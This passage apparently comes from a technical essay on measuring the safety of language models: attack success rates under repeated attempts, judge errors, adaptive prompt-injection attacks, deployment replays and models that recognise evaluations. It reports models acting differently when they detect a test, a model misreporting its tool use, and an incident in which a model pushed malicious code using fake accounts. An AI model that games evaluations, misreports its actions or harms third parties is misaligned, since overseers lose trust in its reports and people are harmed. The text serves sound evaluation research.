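| At least one success in 50 attempts | 99.5% | 10% |
| Success in both of two attempts | 1% | 10% |

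System A looks far worse if one success in 50 is enough, since $1-0.9^{50}=0.995$. If the attack has to work every time, system B looks worse. In general, let $p$ be a request's chance of success on one attempt. If attempts are independent, the rate for at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^N\big],$$

averaged over requests. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule, which counts a request only if all $k$ attempts succeed, so its rate is $\mathbb{E}[p^k]$. That rule measures how reliably an attack works. For an attacker who can retry cheaply and needs only one success, the first rule is the relevant one.

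Real systems lie between A and B. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent carries out tasks with tools such as email, and the attacks hid malicious instructions in data that it read. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate over five malicious tasks was 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some of the attacks must therefore have had very little chance of succeeding, even when repeated.

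According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show that an attack on a version operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would have been enough to reach 98%. The conditions mattered even more than the number of attempts, because in a restricted coding environment the success rate stayed at 0% through 200 attempts.

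Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of $p$ over requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. For large $N$, the rate is then approximately

$$1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. A system with $a=0.4$ and $b=3.6$ also has a one-attempt rate of 10%, but its rate over 50 attempts is about two thirds. A small $a$ means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so the rate rises slowly.

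Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. One varied the prompt at random, and the other used a model trained to write attacks. The random attack had the lower success rate after one attempt but the higher rate by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, its rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

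The formula assumes that attempts at the same request are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption, and so does an operator who blocks an account after repeated attacks. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values of $a$ and $b$ describe the chosen requests and test procedure, so they may change with a different list of requests.

### The best of 392 against a single try

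One published comparison reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack and 0.31 for an established one on a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the two numbers measure different things. For each request, the new method drew eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings and submitted the most promising of the 392 to the judge. The established method got one response per request. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with probability $1-0.99^{392}\approx0.98$. The established method had produced 500 candidate prompts for each request before settling on one, so a fairer test would have given it 392 attempts too.

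They also tested the original study's claim that the sampling settings made the model more vulnerable. They sampled 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the responses became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others.

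Suppose an attack has a 0.4 chance of succeeding on each attempt for one request and no chance for another. The average success rate is 20% for one attempt and 50% over 49 attempts. If the chances shift to 0.37 and 0.03, the one-attempt rate is still 20%, but the rate over 49 attempts rises to 89%. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the one-attempt rate also rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings themselves seem to have had some effect in that version.

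Repeated sampling is a strong baseline. A comparison of 17 attack methods reported a success rate of 0.88 for the best one on the 7-billion-parameter model, counting a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. Most of the other methods scored below 0.6 on this model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests unmodified, drew 50 responses to each, and got 0.83. The two studies used different judges, so the gap of 0.05 doesn't exactly measure what the best method adds.

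The term "Top-1" is also ambiguous. Some studies count a request as a success if any of several attacks succeeds on it, while others report the success rate of the single attack that does best over all requests. If five attacks each succeed on a different two of ten requests, the rate is 100% under the first definition and 20% under the second.

Choosing the best attack and reporting its score on the same requests also inflates its success rate. If 100 attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and testers try each on 50 requests, with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one scores 20% or more is about 92%. Testing the chosen attack on fresh requests removes this bias.

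### Requests that were not harmful

The 160 requests in that comparison were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI providers, but some asked only for ordinary information, such as how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many requests asked only whether the model was able to do something.

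The original study concluded that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially successful in this category, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. If most of the answers break no rule, that figure is weak evidence of how well the ban works. Counting answers to harmless requests as successful attacks can even penalise good behaviour. If a fifth of the requests on a list are harmless and a system answers those and no others, the attack success rate against it is 20%, while a system that refuses everything scores 0% and looks safer.

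Success rates are also hard to compare between categories because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A model may appear more vulnerable on adult content than on hate speech because the adult-content requests are milder. If both sets were drawn from real user requests, the comparison would make sense, but it would describe how the model behaves in use, not how vulnerable it is to a determined attacker.

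An average over goals also gives minor and serious harms equal weight. One of CAISI's five tasks was to send an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient. Another was to send out a user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Each task had a one-fifth weight in the 57% average. Even a low success rate on the ransom task could be the most important result in the test.

### How judge errors shift the rate

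Let $t$ be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per request, the expected rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}]=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the same judge scores two equally vulnerable systems and is right 80% of the time on both. The error rates below follow from their figures.

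| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, $\alpha$ | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes recognised, $t$ | 76% | 90% |
| Failures counted as successes, $f$ | 16% | 30% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. With the second system's error rates, a true success rate of 1% would be measured as about 31%. Testers can recover the true rate as $(\text{measured rate}-f)/(t-f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of failed attacks the judge counts as successes and $t$ is the fraction of real successes it detects. To estimate $f$ and $t$, they need human labels for each system and attack, since the judge's errors can differ between them.

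The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT.

Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's false alarms on the measured success rate. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, independently each time, a system that never complies appears to fail on $1-0.98^{50}\approx64\%$ of requests over 50 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found evidence of this effect in an audit with 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, an attack that samples many variants of a prompt had the highest measured rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. They recommend collecting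 several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

The audit found that judges did little better than chance, and its title refers to this result. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, one widely used judge was right 45% of the time when a Llama model answered unmodified requests and 58% of the time when a Gemma model did. But the researchers labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges' accuracy over all responses would probably be much higher. The finding is still worrying, because attack success rates are calculated by counting flagged responses. By the audit's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, though the percentages printed beside these counts are swapped.

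Even the human labels depend on a success criterion. The annotators counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, including when the instructions it gave wouldn't work. This criterion is reasonable for testing whether a model refuses. A study of how much a model helps real criminals would need to check whether the instructions work, and would probably report a lower success rate.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

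A fixed list of attacks is a perturbation distribution that someone chose before seeing the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attacks to suit it, so each defence faces a different distribution. Using the same prompts for every defence then no longer makes a comparison fair, and testers have to give attackers the same time, knowledge and number of attempts against each one. These conditions are part of the threat model, and an attack success rate reported without them is incomplete.

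CAISI's tests show how much the choice of attacks can matter. The 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against it on some tasks in a simulated workplace and tested them on others. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that many defences that had looked strong failed against adaptive attacks, including two for which the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to over 95%.

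The length of an adaptive test also affects its result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed, so they would probably have passed a 200-round test. A filter on the system's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence that the filter works against this attacker, but the usual confidence bound for 15,000 independent draws doesn't apply, because an adaptive attacker's attempts depend on one another.

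Fixed lists remain useful for checking that an old weakness hasn't returned and for comparing models on the same attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, calls the model the company's most robust to date on an external benchmark of attacks hidden in data. That ranking holds for the attacks in the benchmark. Lists also lose their value as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness evaluations, so those tests can hardly distinguish between them any more.

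An attack success rate can depend as much on how the attacks were chosen as on the system under test. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on agents, and over 60,000 succeeded, about 3%. The organisers built a benchmark from the competition's data, and its success rate was close to 100% for every agent they tested. The 3% rate averages over everything participants tried, while the benchmark rate averages over attacks selected for their strength. Neither is the rate an operator should expect from real attackers, who may be less skilled than the competitors or may reuse their best attacks.

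Duplicates also distort the average. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection may contain one attack repeated many times. If a system blocks 900 variants of one attack but fails against 100 others that are all different, the attack success rate is 10%. Grouping the variants and giving each group equal weight raises it to about 99%. But equal weighting is also a choice, and someone still has to decide when two attacks count as the same.

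### Red teaming as proof of existence

Many red teamers look for examples of failure and don't try to measure anything. One confirmed example refutes the claim that a system never behaves in a certain way, and this requires no distribution over attacks or aggregation rule. Red teaming can also uncover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to include in a list of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming and criticize attack success rates that people compare.

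A successful attack proves that a system can fail only if the success criterion is sound. As with attacks on image classifiers, a search that finds no successful attack is weak evidence that none exists. Once every system has failed at least once, existence proofs no longer help a buyer choose between them. In a later competition, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was hijacked at least once, but that the number of successful attacks differed greatly between models.

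Those counts depend on who took part and which models they concentrated on. The competition also found that attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. This result depends less on who took part and what they targeted. If every attack that breaks one model also breaks a second, the second model's attack success rate is at least as high as the first's under any distribution over those attacks. The competition found only a tendency, and its evidence covers only the attacks that participants discovered.

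## Drawing tests from expected use

Attack lists and competitions do not show which attacks real people will try. Operators often know much more about ordinary use, because they have records from earlier users. A tester can then draw inputs from the expected-use distribution, the distribution of inputs the system will receive in deployment, and use those records to justify the choice.

### Operational profiles

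Software engineers have drawn tests from expected use for decades. John Musa, a reliability engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described the method in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). An operational profile lists the operations users perform and the probability of each. Musa built it by starting with types of customer and working down to single operations. Testers then pick operations at random with these probabilities, so the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate in use.

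Suppose a bank's telephone assistant has three operations:

| Operation | Share of calls | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading out a balance | 70% | 0.1% |
| Making a transfer | 25% | 0.5% |
| Disputing a charge | 5% | 4% |

The failure rate in use is $0.7\times0.1+0.25\times0.5+0.05\times4\approx0.4\%$. A test with equally many calls of each kind would give 1.5%, almost four times as much. The equal split is better for finding faults in how disputes are handled, but it overstates how often callers experience a failure. The weighted average counts a misread balance the same as a lost transfer, so Musa's method allows separate tests for rare operations with serious consequences, such as an emergency shutdown.

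An image classifier has no list of operations. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021 to divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

$$\text{failure rate}=\sum_i q_i\lambda_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that an input in use falls into cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the share of that cell that the network misclassifies. A region where the network is fragile then counts only as much as people use it. The difficulty is in estimating $q_i$. Photographs have far too many cells to count, so the estimate has to come from another model, which may be wrong.

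For a chatbot, nobody needs to write the profile down. A random sample of logged conversations is already a sample from it.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI described evaluations built from its users' conversations in December 2025. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the approach on four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. It works like this:

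1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and remove identifying information.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Let the new model write the next reply.
4. Let a grading model check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of tools.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

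The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the procedure after the model's release. They compared the replays with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the prompt set did so in 7, about as many as expected by chance.

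The replays did less well against a much simpler forecast, that every rate stays the same as under the previous model. The replays were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better ($p=0.66$). Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, which favours the simple forecast, and the replays were closer for only 3 of these. They were closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed more, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change more.

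The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

Such an error can arise because users started asking for different things or because the replay did not reproduce the real environment. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where the inputs are right by construction and only the environment can be wrong. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the replay had reproduced it perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Over a single release, then, it was easier to get a good sample of inputs than to reproduce the environment accurately.

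Copying the environment is hardest for agents, since their actions depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second model imitated the tools. A judge compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

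Replays can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody had listed. According to Williams and colleagues, an automated search of replies from GPT-5.1 would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. That is a single, fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how well the search finds rarer ones. OpenAI has also used AI judges to find points in past conversations where a user's mood worsened and assess whether the model had caused this.

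### Parts of a larger system

Many products chain several language-model calls together. One component may rewrite the user's question, another retrieve documents and a third write the answer. Developers often test each component on its own with clean, handmade inputs. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, propose that a component's test inputs should follow the distribution of what it receives in production. If component $i$ feeds component $j$, a test of $j$ meets their condition when

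$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{prod}}\,\|\,P_{\text{eval}})=\sum_t P_{\text{prod}}(t)\log\frac{P_{\text{prod}}(t)}{P_{\text{eval}}(t)}<\delta,$$

where $t$ runs over the outputs of $i$ and $\delta$ is a tolerance that the tester chooses. The divergence is infinite if production contains any output that the test lacks.

Suppose the component that writes answers is right 98% of the time on clean documents and 60% of the time on messy ones. If the retrieval component returns messy documents in 30% of cases, the answers will be right $0.7\times98+0.3\times60\approx87\%$ of the time, whereas a test on clean documents alone would give 98%.

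Nilayam and Nayak compared the outputs of each component of a commercial assistant, over 1,500 runs, with the expected outputs in the test data. Apart from the retrieval component, the average gap ranged from 0.05 for a component that classifies the user's message to 0.70 for the one that writes the answer, on a scale where 0 means identical. The retrieval component had a gap of 0.90, mainly because it retrieves broadly and the test data listed only the relevant documents. These gaps measure something different from the divergence in the condition. If half the expected outputs are "yes" and half "no", a component that always gives the opposite answer has the largest possible gap but a divergence of zero.

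The gaps were still useful for finding outdated tests. Someone had raised the number of retrieved passages from 10 to 20 without updating the expected outputs, which then covered at most half of what the later components received. Tests of the whole system had not revealed the problem, and in tests of single components it would have looked like a fault in the components themselves.

### From the test rate to the deployment rate

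Even a careful sample will differ somewhat from later use. Two bounds limit how much this difference can change the failure rate. Let $P$ be the distribution of test inputs, $Q$ the distribution in deployment and $f(x)$ the probability that the system fails on input $x$. The failure rate is $r_P=\sum_x P(x)f(x)$ in testing and $r_Q=\sum_x Q(x)f(x)$ in deployment.

The first bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of inputs. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, the difference in failure rates is greatest if the system always fails on inputs that are more common in deployment and never fails on the others:

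$$r_Q-r_P=\sum_x\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)f(x)\ \le\sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)}\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The deployment rate is at most the test rate plus the distance. If 5% of next month's conversations are of a new kind and the rest are like the sample, the distance is at most 0.05.

The second bound uses the largest density ratio, $w=\max_x Q(x)/P(x)$. No input is more than $w$ times as common in deployment as in the test, so

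$$r_Q=\sum_x\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x)f(x)\ \le\ w\,r_P.$$

If some topic makes up 1% of the test inputs and 20% of real use, $w$ is at least 20.

Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Solving $(1-r)^{3000}=0.05$ gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate $r$ under the test distribution, with 95% confidence. The next table shows what this limit implies for deployment and what more testing would add.

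| Tests without a failure | Limit on the test rate | Deployment, distance 0.05 | Deployment, ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% | 0.2% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5.001% | 0.02% |

More tests hardly improve the first bound, because it can never fall below the distance. They keep shrinking the second bound, but that bound depends on a much stronger assumption, because the ratio is infinite if even one kind of input occurs in deployment and never in the test.

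Both bounds can be very loose. If the system that fails when a disturbance exceeds 3 faces Gaussian disturbances with standard deviation 1 in real use, its true failure rate is 0.135%. The tester who drew disturbances uniformly between −2 and 2 found no failures. The distance between the test and real distributions is about 0.23, so the first bound allows a failure rate of 23%. The second bound gives no limit, because real disturbances can fall outside the tested range, which makes the ratio of real to test likelihood infinite. For the tester who used Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2, that ratio is never more than 2, so the measured failure rate of 6.7% gives a bound of 13.4%. Testing with a wider spread than real use keeps the ratio finite but raises the failure rate measured in testing.

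The tolerance in Nilayam and Nayak's condition can be interpreted the same way. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. A tolerance of $\delta=0.005$ limits this distance to at most 0.05, so a component's failure rate can be at most 5 percentage points higher in production than in its test.

Neither bound helps unless someone can justify a value for the distance or the ratio. With text, testers can't estimate these values directly from the data because almost every long conversation is unique. The best justification comes from how the tester drew the sample. If the test inputs are a random sample of last month's traffic, the distance between the test distribution and last month's distribution is zero, and the tester only has to estimate how much use has changed since then. Both bounds also assume that $f$ is the same in the test and in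 deployment, so they don't cover a system deployed with different settings or safeguards.

### Failures too rare for the sample

A failure that occurs once in a million requests has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests. If users send 100 million requests, it will occur about 100 times. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that even with 100,000 conversations, a failure has to occur at a rate of at least about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

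Testers can sample risky topics more heavily and then correct for the oversampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest for later versions of their method. They first have to guess which topics are risky. Suppose a failure occurs only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of use, and only in one in 1,000 of those. A tester would expect 0.03 failures in 3,000 conversations drawn from all use, but 3 failures in 3,000 conversations about medicines. Multiplying the rate measured in the medicine conversations by 1% gives the rate over all use.

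Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. A query that gets a harmless response may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many responses, or directly calculate the probability of one specific harmful response. A test of 1,000 queries then yields 1,000 probabilities, even if every response was harmless.

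Most of the risk usually comes from the few worst queries. Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect that for large $n$

$$-\log p_n\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

with constants $C$ and $k$. On suitable axes this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

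For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and under the formula it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 should have $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%.

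Small probabilities also add up across different queries, as they do when an attacker retries one request. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. Its forecasts of the worst query's probability of producing a specific harmful text were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders and was too optimistic 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation method. Forecasts improved with more data. When the extrapolation method used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of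 the true value. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, which counted any response containing a telltale keyword as a success, it correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more often than not.

A factor of ten is a lot when deciding whether to release a model, but a test without failures gives no such forecast. The more serious weakness is in the assumptions. The test queries have to come from the same distribution as deployment queries, but in the main experiments another model generated them on request, so the results don't show how well the method works on real traffic. The longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude, which is less than the step from a test to billions of requests. The line can also predict only failures that build up gradually. If one request in a million contains a phrase that takes the model from almost never complying to always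 complying, the ten worst queries out of 1,000 won't reveal it.

### Models that recognise tests

A distance of 0.05 is harmless if the system reacts to the difference between tests and real use only by accident. A model that can tell them apart could behave well in tests and badly in real use, which would bring it close to the worst case that the first bound allows.

How well a detector separates the two puts a lower limit on the distance. Suppose the detector labels a share $u$ of test inputs and a share $v$ of real inputs as tests. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each kind, is $a=\tfrac12(u+1-v)$. The inputs it labels as tests are a set whose probability differs by $u-v$ between the two distributions, so

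$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\ \ge\ u-v\ =\ 2a-1.$$

Even an accuracy of 60% implies a distance of at least 0.2. For example, a detector could label every test correctly but mistake 80% of real use for tests, giving it a balanced accuracy of 60%. A model that misbehaves only when this detector reports real use would pass every test and fail on 20% of real inputs.

In experiments, models have recognised tests far better than that. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. An AUROC of 0.83 implies a distance of at least 0.42. Williams and colleagues later asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own sessions. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the sessions from each of six groups of ordinary evaluations, and 5.38% of real conversations. The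 distance is therefore at least 0.93 for every group, so a perfect score on such tests sets practically no limit on the failure rate in use. Much of this recognition came from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of sessions designed to detect scheming, 1.2% of those designed to detect reward hacking, and 0.018% of real conversations. Written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the model, so the true shares could be higher. OpenAI also states that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the outside evaluator Apollo Research gave evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude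 Opus 4.6.

Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. This is strong evidence that they lack the cues that reveal ordinary evaluations as tests. It doesn't prove that the distance is small, because a detector can only establish a lower limit on it. A better detector, or one trained to tell replays from live traffic, might find a difference.

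### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

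The model often reasoned that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. If it sincerely believed this, its behaviour would be weaker evidence of what it would do to people it took to be real. AISI therefore replayed the scenario in a simulated environment and varied what it told the model. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) adds that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The model's arguments that the targets were simulated were invalid, and models from other companies gave similar results.

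Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The replays support this, since a sincere belief in the simulation should have weakened when the model was told that the target was real. The support is inconclusive, because the replays were simulations and the model may not have believed what it was told.

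Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. The attack rate alone can't settle this. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the runs it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10% of runs as tests, the measured rate is 18%. If a later version recognises 60%, the rate falls to 8%, even though its behaviour in real situations is the same.

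The 9 runs out of 43 aren't an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use either. AISI points out that the configurations it tested were not commercially available and that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The transfer bounds don't apply, because the released system had safeguards that the tested one lacked.

### More realistic samples for explanations

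The same problem arises when explanation methods query a model with artificial inputs. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) confirmed earlier findings that developers can hide a model's bias from these methods by building the model to behave differently on artificial samples than on real cases.

*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) proposes making LIME more robust by using more realistic samples. LIME normally varies each feature with Gaussian noise, which produces combinations that real data rarely contain. The proposed version trains a generator on real records. For each case to be explained, the generator produces new records based on that case's categories, such as race or gender, and a second network discards the unrealistic ones. LIME then fits its linear model to the rest.

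They tested this on deliberately biased models, designed to decide by a single sensitive feature and conceal its use. The table gives the share of explanations that correctly ranked that feature first.

| Data | Ordinary LIME | Realistic samples | Realistic samples, sampler known to the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German credit | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
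| Communities and crime | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

The last dataset has 100 features, so requiring the sensitive feature to rank first is a demanding standard. That feature was among the top ten in 84% of explanations there, up from 9%. The method clearly helps, but results on the credit data fell by half once the adversary had access to the sampler. An explanation based on realistic samples may also assign importance to a feature that the model never uses, as with conditional replacement in Shapley values.

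### Where records of use fall short

The way people use models changes, sometimes quickly. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was deployed than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing tests from the most recent conversations, but even those can't include what people will do with abilities that no earlier model had. New tools are a particular problem, because a request such as "book the cheapest flight" carries different risks once the model can pay.

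Privacy also restricts the data. The replays of ChatGPT conversations included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. If a share $e$ of all use is missing and the failure rate in the rest is $r$, the overall rate can be as high as $(1-e)\,r+e$. If 30% were missing and the measured rate were 0.1%, the overall rate could be as high as about 30%. The true rate is probably far lower, but the replays alone can't show that. People may well choose temporary chats for the very requests that a safety test needs to include.

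Outside researchers usually have no access to these records. Sheahan and Carroll instead tried WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' conversations with older versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Replaying about 100,000 of them with newer models predicted the real rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for data that old. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they hardly resemble long tasks with tools.

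Attackers are the hardest case, because they choose their inputs after seeing the system. Past records contain attacks tried on earlier models, and a new model may have different weaknesses. Someone who finds a prompt that works can also send it a million times or publish it, so an input that was absent from the sample can become common within a day.

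## Choosing a distribution when use is unknown or hostile

A new product has no records of use, and an attacker has no reason to behave as past users did. In either case, a tester can assume the worst input in a declared set, assume the worst distribution near a known one, or declare several distributions and report the result under each. Each option replaces the missing knowledge with an assumption that others can inspect.

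### The worst case over a declared set

The minimax choice is the system whose worst result over the declared set is least bad. Suppose assistant A fails on every request that contains a certain rare phrase and on no others, while assistant B fails 5% of the time on every request. The worst failure rate is 100% for A and 5% for B, so the minimax choice is B. But if the phrase occurs in one ordinary request in 10,000, A fails on 0.01% of ordinary requests, and B fails 500 times as often.

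B is the better choice only if someone is likely to search for the phrase, and even then its advantage depends on the number of attempts. An attacker who can try B 100 times succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.95^{100}\approx0.994$. A worst-case claim therefore has to include the number of attempts allowed.

A threat model justifies using the worst case over a set of perturbations if someone has the motive and means to search for failures, and if something other than the tester's convenience limits the set. Norm balls usually lack such a limit, since nothing stops an attacker from changing a pixel by nine steps instead of eight. Limits that software enforces are much better. If a form accepts at most 200 characters and locks an account after ten attempts, the declared set describes what an attacker with one account can do, and an auditor can check that it does.

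The worst case is too pessimistic to guide a decision when it is the same for every option. In CAISI's competition, participants hijacked agents built on all 13 leading models at least once, so every one of those models fails in the worst case, and a buyer can't use that result to choose between them. A minimax rule with no penalty for refusals would select a system that refuses every request. The worst case may also never happen. If vibration in a camera mount stays below a known strength, a failure at ten times that strength is no reason to reject the camera.

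### The worst distribution near a reference

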